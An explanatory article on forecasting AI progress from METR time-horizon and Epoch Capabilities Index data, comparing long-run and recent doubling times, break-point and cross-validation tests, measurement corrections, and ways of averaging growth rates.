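# Forecasting AI progress when recent growth is faster than the long-run trend

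## The two growth rates and why the choice between them matters

Forecasters often predict AI progress by fitting a growth rate to the measured capabilities of successive models and extending it forward. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, which forecasters call the long-run trend. The recent trend, among models released since 2024, is faster. Forecasters now have to decide how much to rely on each.

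Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 a year, a four-month one by 8, and a 3.6-month one by about 10. Over three years, the time horizon grows 35-fold, 512-fold and roughly 1,000-fold, respectively. The two faster doubling times are well within the range of published estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and at 89 days for models since 2024.

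### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software and machine learning work, that take a human from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

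To find out how long each task takes, they had skilled professionals attempt most of them, over 800 attempts in all, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks they relied on their own estimates. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

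p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms. Under the curve, the model then has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task, a 50% chance for a two-hour task and a 20% chance for a ten-hour task.

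A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, though people often read it as the time an AI works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of about that length, and success on individual tasks varies widely. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks close to that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also for people new to the problem. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

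Any single estimate of a model's time horizon is rough. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months later, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The growth rate is more certain, because an unusually hard or easy set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together and leaves the slope much the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

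### The formulas

If H0 is the time horizon today and D is the doubling time, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

A doubling time of D months gives a yearly multiplier of 2^(12/D), and a yearly multiplier M implies a doubling time of 12/log2(M) months. Growing from H0 to a target takes log2(target/H0) doublings, so the wait is D × log2(target/H0) months.

Taking logarithms of the first formula gives log2 H(t) = log2 H0 + t/D, a straight line with slope 1/D. Forecasters plot time horizons on a logarithmic axis because exponential growth looks straight there and a speedup looks like a steeper line. The slope is 1.7 doublings a year at the seven-month rate and three at the four-month rate. A break in the trend is the date when the line changes from one slope to another. If the doubling time kept shrinking, the line would bend upward.

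One example target is 167 hours, or one month of full-time human work. The starting point is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025 and METR put at 320 minutes on its revised task suite. The target is about 31 times that, or just under five doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 35 months | October 2028 |
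| 4 months | 8× | 20 months | July 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 18 months | May 2027 |

Being wrong about the starting value, H0, by a factor of two shifts the forecast date by one doubling time, however distant the target, whereas an error in D matters more for more distant targets. The interval for Opus 4.5 on the revised suite, 170 to 729 minutes, shifts the date by about 15 months at the seven-month rate, the same as the gap between the first two rows of the table. For a target of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the shift from the starting value is still 15 months, but the gap between the two rates grows to 26.

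### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons come from one family of tasks. The research group Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (not a doubling time here), and α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because different models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, fitting all the scores at once puts an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they share no benchmark.

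The data don't determine the zero or the unit of that scale. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose both, and picked one old benchmark as the reference. The public index uses a rescaled version. In the scores published by Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, both without error intervals, which suggests that these two models are the anchors. If so, an ECI point is one twentieth of the distance between them, much as a degree Celsius is one hundredth of the distance between the freezing and boiling points of water.

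On such a scale, growth rates can be compared as ratios, so it makes sense to say that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The scores themselves can't be compared this way, so a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130.

Steady progress adds a constant number of points to the ECI each year, but it multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor. Ho and colleagues linked the two measures by fitting the logarithm of the time horizon to C, with a good but imperfect fit (R² of 0.85). On that fit, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 7.6 a year at the leading models' average pace, doubling roughly every four months. Combining the fit with the two anchor models gives roughly four to five ECI points per doubling.

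### Where the computation goes

Both measures record outputs. Explanations of the speedup, and doubts about how long it can continue, mostly concern three places where developers spend computation.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text and other data, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the errors. This takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment for a standard language model, so training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes a hundred times as much compute. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute, and forecasters multiply training compute by these efficiency gains to get effective compute. For GPT-2, the oldest model in METR's record, pre-training was the only stage.

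Post-training is everything after that, and most of its computation now goes to reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. The grader can be as simple as a program that runs the model's code and checks the output. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computation, since one attempt at a long task may run to many thousands of words and receive only one score. Epoch AI notes that the speedup in its index roughly coincides with the turn to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A stage of training that starts small can grow very fast until it takes up a large share of the computing budget, after which it can grow only about as fast as the budget.

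A developer pays for a model's training once, but pays for inference compute every time the model answers or acts. A model can use more inference compute by reasoning longer, checking its work or trying several approaches, and this improves its results up to a point. This complicates measurement, because a model's horizon depends partly on how much inference compute the tester allows. METR sets a limit on each run and checks whether the limit was high enough.

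### Three separate uncertainties

People who disagree about which rate to use tend to mix up three questions: whether the speedup is real, whether it will last, and whether the measure tracks useful ability. Someone can be confident about one and unsure about the others.

Part of the speedup could be an artefact of having few models and an uneven scale of task difficulty. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025 and put little confidence in a trend fitted to them alone. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, though the models were largely the same. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the revised suite have measured human times, so consistent errors in the estimates for the other 26 would distort the latest part of the curve most. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,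 found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so a model's horizon can rise through that range with little real improvement. GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour nine months later, so some of the 2024 surge may come from this unevenness. But it can't explain the growth since then, which has been on longer tasks, or the speedup in the ECI, which doesn't use human times.

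A real speedup can still fade or build on itself. Kwa and colleagues expected training for agentic work and the automation of AI research to speed the trend up, and limits on compute to slow it down. Past data provide little evidence about either effect. The METR author quoted above cites a well-known forecasting model from a group called AI Futures, in which a single assumption about how the doubling time changes can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

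A long time horizon on METR's tasks may not carry over to other kinds of work. The tasks are self-contained and can be graded by a program, which also makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's next round of results. Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), describes continued exponential gains in some capabilities alongside weak judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

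How a forecaster should adjust for this gap depends on whether it is constant or growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success inferred from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work, and finds the inferred ones 33 and 41 times longer. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so it would delay every forecast date by about 35 months at the seven-month doubling time, or 20 months at the four-month one, without changing the growth rate. The evidence is much weaker on whether the gap is growing than on how large it is. Naam argues that it is growing. If so, horizons on real work are doubling more slowly than the benchmark's, but his evidence on OpenAI's growth covers only June to October. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace, which suggests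 a constant gap, though a program graded those tasks too.

### What turns on the answer

The choice of growth rate most often matters for forecasting when AI will be able to do month-long tasks. Kwa and colleagues chose one month because new employees start to become useful after about that long, and because software that could do a month's work unaided might transform the economy or cause catastrophic harm. Their central estimate was mid-2029 on the long-run trend and around 2027 on the 2024–2025 trend. If the faster trend holds, a government drafting rules or a company planning its security has about two years less to prepare.

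The choice of growth rate also affects shorter forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, and she raised her guess in case the recent trend was the better guide (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A four-month doubling time would have given nearly 50. Within weeks METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

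The growth rate also affects how long a test suite stays reliable. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its 2026 suite. Starting from Opus 4.5's level, the long-run trend would have reached that limit in 11 months, while growth with a four-month doubling time would have reached it in six. METR posted the warning after five and a half months.

At least one company, Anthropic, has a safety policy that depends on a growth rate, through a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets this threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. She reads METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)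 as showing that Anthropic has already met it, because progress on an internal version of the ECI was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Outsiders can't fully check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The result also depends on the baseline, because it is much easier to double the slower growth rate of 2019 to 2023 than the rate of 2024 and 2025, which already reflected one speedup.

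## Testing whether the trend has changed

A few fast releases in a row can look like a new trend. To test whether the growth rate changed, a forecaster picks a measure, decides which AI models to include, and fits both a straight line and curves that bend. The forecaster then compares the fits, first with a penalty for extra parameters and then by how well each predicts AI models left out of the fit. If a curve with a bend still does better, the forecaster checks whether the bend disappears when some data points are dropped, and whether the measurement itself could have caused it.

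### Which models, and from what date

The measure should be one on which steady progress gives a straight line, which means the logarithm of the time horizon or the ECI score as it stands. METR and Epoch AI usually count only models that beat every earlier one on release, because a run of small, cheap models would otherwise drag the line down. That leaves few points. METR's record has 17 such models on its original tasks and 11 on the revised ones. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR fitted a separate trend to each period:

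| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record, from 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days |
| From 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the revised tasks, so the 196.5-day figure is based on old estimates for those three models and new estimates for the rest.

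In both columns, the doubling time shrinks as the starting date moves later. This could reflect a real speedup or an unlucky choice of starting date. Progress was slow in 2023: on the revised tasks, the March and November versions of GPT-4 have horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. A fit that begins in 2024 starts at the end of this plateau and includes all of the faster growth that followed. The doubling time from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later, is 151 days. That is still shorter than the long-run doubling time, but much longer than the 89 days from the fit that begins in 2024.

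The revision made the trend steeper because it lowered the horizons of some older models and raised those of some newer ones. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, increasing the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A model's horizon depends heavily on the tasks near the limit of its ability, so changes to short tasks mostly affect older models and changes to long tasks mostly affect newer ones. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. On the original tasks, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 289 minutes between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which is 5.7 doublings, averaging 172 days each. On the revised tasks, it grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings, averaging 151 days each. METR also changed its testing software, which had a relatively small effect.

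METR concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and therefore a slightly different trend. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* instead treated the new figures as confirming a speedup that METR had only tentatively suggested in 2025. The figures are weak confirmation, because METR had mostly re-measured the same models on many of the same tasks.

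### Fitting a break

Comparing the whole record with its latest part is a crude test, since the latest part is in both. A better one fits a line with a hinge:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the capability score, t is the date and τ is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. If c is zero, the trend did not change.

A hinged line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more parameters. Statisticians correct for this with the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

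AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. With 17 data points, ln n is 2.83, so adding two parameters increases the penalty by 4 points in AIC and 5.7 in BIC.

Epoch AI ran this test on the ECI, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It tried 5,000 break dates and kept the one that gave the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 ECI points per year before that date to 15.5 after it.

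| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (2 parameters) | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Line with one break (4 parameters) | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The model with a break fits better by about 9 points before the penalties for extra parameters, and by 5.2 points on AIC and 3.4 on BIC after them. In Epoch AI's calculation, the BIC difference amounts to a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means the data are 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one. Someone who had put the odds at three to one against a break would now put them at about two to one in favour. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, and the Bayes factor may be a little too high because the formula counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, although searching thousands of dates gives the model more chances to fit noise.

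Epoch AI then resampled the data 2,000 times. The hinged line scored better than the straight one on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speedup ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. So the speedup is much better established than its date, and the data are too imprecise to support explaining it by an event in one particular month.

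The date of the break is just as uncertain for time horizons. Epoch AI put it in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. But refitting the trend thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of METR's leading models, gives a median break date in late April 2024, and 5% of the dates fall at the start of 2023 or earlier.

The 40% increase is half the size of the one implied by METR's own fits to its original tasks, in which growth since 2024 is 80% faster than over the whole record. The plateau probably explains some of the difference. A separate fit to models from 2024 on can start from the low point that the plateau left, whereas a hinged line must join the earlier trend. Growth that is 40% faster shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months, rather than three or four.

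### Predicting models outside the fit

Penalties for extra parameters indirectly assess how well a curve predicts the capabilities of future AI models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this directly on four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon on the revised tasks. The third was an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME, an American school competition. The fourth was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

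Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | One constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new slope for reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with or without a break | A break, if BIC favours it |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A slope that rises steadily |
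| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration of adjustable strength |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Growth proportional to the level reached |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale here, so the global linear curve represents ordinary exponential growth. The exponential curve represents much faster growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

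The test, called expanding-window cross-validation, checks how well each curve would have predicted later scores from earlier ones. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the end of the record. It scored each curve by its root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, over the six months after each cutoff. It chose the six-month window in advance, as a compromise between forecasting a useful distance ahead and having enough data to check the forecasts.

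Epoch AI also varied which models it counted. One version used record-setters, another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two tracked the best available score each day. One of the daily versions drew a straight line between records so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. Epoch AI then dropped single models, or blocks covering a tenth of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would perform best. Any curve that did better than the original top performer in at least 5% of these trials was included in the set of best performers. The broad conclusions held in all four versions.

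Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and across those three, separating reasoning models from the others gave the best predictions. Reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted about as well on one measure or another, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. Epoch AI also chose the split with hindsight, since no forecaster in early 2024 knew which distinction between models would matter. Within a few months, developers gave models more inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning, and the data can't separate the effects of these three changes.

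WeirdML, by contrast, showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting, but also points out that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in the trend.

### A jump or a steeper slope

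Whether scores jumped once or began rising on a steeper slope matters a great deal for forecasting, because only a steeper slope continues. Epoch AI revisited the ECI with data accessed in September 2026 and found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at about 132.6. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. A forecaster who drew one line from early 2024 to early 2025 would count this one-off gain as part of the growth rate and extend it for years.

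A jump could also help explain why the estimated break is in April 2024, five months before those models came out. A hinged line can't jump, so to fit a sudden rise it has to turn upwards earlier, which puts the estimated break before the jump.

The change may have begun before reasoning models. The average of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models covers two different years. In Epoch AI's scores, the best non-reasoning score rose 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The second year's pace was close to that of reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points either way, so progress in 2023 may not have been as flat as it looks, but time horizons show the same plateau. Some of the apparent speedup comes from comparing recent growth with an unusually slow year, and that part gives no reason to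 expect fast growth in future.

Progress on the public ECI since September 2024 has been close to a straight line, with no sign of a second break. In mid-August 2026, the highest score was two points below that line. This gap equals about seven weeks of progress and is well within the normal scatter. METR measured the near-doubling of pace at Anthropic on the company's internal version of the index.

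### Curves that fit equally well

Epoch AI's study compared steady growth with acceleration. None of its five smooth accelerating curves can level off, and it didn't try an S-curve. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis posted in 2026, included one. It used item response theory, a statistical method from exam marking that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. METR's method treats tasks of the same length as equally hard, but the reanalysis lets their difficulty vary. It tried four paths for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law, and a saturating curve that flattens at a ceiling.

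All four fitted about equally well. The author scored them by how probable each makes the data when parts are left out, and the scores differed by at most about six points on a logarithmic scale. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. Where the curves part company is in the future:

| Path of ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
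|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The month here appears to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, so the dates are later than they would be for a working month of 167 hours. The 125-year threshold for an automated programmer comes from the AI Futures model.

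All of these dates are consistent with the data. The choice among the three rising curves moves the central date by ten months for the one-month horizon and by two and a half years for the 125-year horizon. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed the starting assumption about that date. Forecasts beyond the end of the record therefore depend mostly on the forecaster's view of causes, such as how much further developers can scale up training.

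A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of these curves wouldn't fit the early years. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author refitted the curves to all the data and again found that they performed about equally well, but adding the older models produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The author never tried a line with a break, the obvious candidate for such data. The result therefore reduces confidence about the shape of growth since 2024 without weakening the case for a break that year.

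The saturating curve looks less plausible now than when the author fitted it to models up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Horizons could still level off at a higher value, since an S-curve is nearly indistinguishable from a straight line until it starts to bend.

According to the same reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the two models differed in how they handled tasks with estimated human times. Whoever is right, an error by a constant factor would leave the growth rate much the same.

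### When the tests run out

The slope of the recent trend depends on the latest models, which are the hardest to measure because they can do nearly everything in the test suite. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks at least some of the time, though METR estimated that each would take a person over eight hours. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, one reader concluded from the interval for Opus 4.5, which ran from under two hours to over 20, that there wasn't enough data to be sure of anything. Another replied that many curves besides the logistic fit the success rates, and that they all still show exponential growth.

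METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. It recalculated the horizon for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better performance than its real one, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve slope more gently, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks when there are very few very long tasks to constrain it. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that the curve has only two parameters, too few to fit its top and bottom separately.

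Including public tasks can also affect the horizon estimates. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

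The recorded human times are also noisy. By METR's estimate, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates, just as the highest scorers on a noisy exam tend to have been lucky, and this inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate the effect, the author added extra noise to the times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes but made no substantial difference to models before Opus 4.5. The method is very rough, and the author couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere between nothing and 60%.

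These corrections mainly lower the last point on the line, so their effect on the growth rate is easy to calculate. The table below shows the doubling times from GPT-4o (5 minutes, May 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-4o | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, METR's estimate in March 2026 | 88 days | 97 days |
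| 9 hours, with all short tasks passed | 94 days | 109 days |
| 7 h 38 min, corrected for noise | 97 days | 118 days |
| 5 h 20 min, corrected for noise, private tasks only | 106 days | 143 days |

Figures based on two models are rough, but even the harshest correction leaves growth well above the long-run rate. That correction lengthens the doubling time from about three months to nearly five, so a forecaster who uses the 89-day figure is taking every measurement at its most favourable.

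The last column also leaves out the flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it. Growth from there on was only somewhat slower. Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch by replacing the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data, which predicted held-out results better. Their fit doesn't use release dates, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

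ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis found doubling times stable to within 10%, warns that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which nobody outside METR can check. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for an ordinary professional, recent horizons are too low, and true growth is faster than measured. Correcting for this would raise recent horizons, while the noise correction lowers them, and the sizes of both effects are uncertain. He also found that allowing for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, since the recorded times come only from people who succeeded.

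The best way to improve these tests is to add more long tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities still grow exponentially with these tasks included, but that alone doesn't show whether the pace is closer to the recent trend or the long-run one. Longer tasks also make human completion times even harder to measure, since few professionals will spend weeks on a test task.

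### Whether two measures count as two pieces of evidence

The speedup appears in both time horizons and the ECI, which seems to rule out a quirk of either measure, though the agreement is weaker evidence if the two could share the same error. In a comment published by Transformer, a critic of METR's work rejected the argument that similar trends on other benchmarks support METR's. He argued that many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times, use equally unrealistic tasks, and are targets that AI companies train for aggressively.

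The first complaint doesn't apply to the ECI, which doesn't use human times, but the last one does. If developers train for whatever a program can grade, scores on all automatically graded benchmarks will rise together, and their agreement shows only that the training worked. The gains on those tasks are real, but they may overstate progress elsewhere. Epoch AI raises the same concern about its own results, since its three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics. WeirdML, the only measure that fits developers' training poorly, is also the only one without a speedup. The critic would predict this, but one short series is weak evidence.

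A more basic objection is that the scale may be uneven. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. Without such units, we can't say whether progress has sped up, because stretching one part of the scale can turn a bend in the trend into a straight line. This objection applies to the ECI, where record-setting non-reasoning models score from 126 to 138 and reasoning models from 137 to 162. Because the two groups barely overlap, comparing 6 points a year with 14 assumes that a point near 130 represents as much progress as a point near 155, which the scores alone can't confirm.

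Time horizons are less vulnerable to this problem, because an hour of human work has a meaning outside the test. Doubling from 2 to 4 hours needn't be as hard as doubling from 2 to 4 minutes, as the flat stretch shows, but a forecaster who wants to know when AI will manage month-long tasks is interested in the hours themselves. Stretching the ECI scale also wouldn't remove the jump when reasoning models arrived, since the best reasoning models outscored the best non-reasoning models available at the same time.

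Tasks that need judgment would be the most informative check, but testing on them has only just begun. In METR's November update, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised inflated claims about AI, welcomed the move towards such tests and said the results didn't surprise him. A low score at one date doesn't give a growth rate. Until METR has repeated these tasks on several generations of models, nobody can test whether judgment is improving at the old pace, the new one, or more slowly than either.

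## Combining the long-run and recent rates in one forecast

The tests show that a speedup is likely, but its size and duration are uncertain, so a forecaster has reason to use both growth rates. The long-run fit covers more years and models, but some of the slower growth it includes may have ended. The recent fit covers the years most like the near future, but it relies on only a handful of models, and those are hard to measure. Forecasters can treat the two rates as separate scenarios and weight them, draw one rate from a distribution that spans both, average fits to several periods, or let the rate change over time.

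The earlier example of month-long tasks illustrates all four methods. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, has a time horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching a month of work, or 167 hours, takes log2(167 × 60 / 320) = 4.97 doublings. The doubling times are the ones METR fitted to its revised tasks.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Wait | Date for 167 hours |
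|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, from 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.86 | 976 days | July 2028 |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.79 | 650 days | September 2027 |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.12 | 440 days | February 2027 |

### Halfway on which scale?

Suppose a forecaster wants a rate halfway between the long-run and recent trends. The answer depends on what she averages:

| Quantity averaged | Resulting doubling time | Date for 167 hours |
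|---|---|---|
| Doubling times | 143 days | November 2027 |
| Logarithms of doubling times (the geometric mean) | 132 days | September 2027 |
| Growth rates, in doublings a year | 122 days | July 2027 |
| Yearly multipliers, 3.6 and 17.4 | 108 days | May 2027 |

If L is the long-run doubling time and R the recent one, the first three rows use doubling times of (L + R)/2, √(L × R) and 2/(1/L + 1/R). The forecasts in the first and third rows are nearly six months apart, a third of the gap between the two original forecasts, only because they average L and R differently.

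The best scale for averaging depends on the question. If the question is when the horizon will reach a fixed target, averaging doubling times gives the midpoint of the two forecast dates, because the wait is proportional to the doubling time. If the question is how long the horizon will be on a fixed date, growth rates are the natural choice, because the logarithm of the horizon rises in proportion to them. The geometric mean is a reasonable default because it gives the same answer whether the forecaster starts from doubling times or growth rates. Averaging yearly multipliers is hard to defend, since the result depends on the arbitrary choice of a year. Averaging monthly multipliers instead gives a doubling time of 121 days.

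The geometric mean, 132 days, is also very close to METR's fit for models since 2023. This only weakly supports a middle rate, because all three fits include the same recent models.

### A weighted mixture of two scenarios

A mixture keeps the two trends apart. The forecaster writes out a full forecast for each scenario, including its uncertainty, and chooses a weight w for the recent one. The combined forecast is

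P(target reached by date t) = w × P_recent(t) + (1 − w) × P_long-run(t)

In a simulation, each run first picks a scenario with those odds and then draws everything else.

In the example, we hold the two doubling times fixed and vary only the starting horizon. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings. This gives the date a standard deviation of about 47 days in the recent scenario and 105 days in the long-run one. With equal weights, the combined forecast has one peak in February 2027 and another in July 2028.

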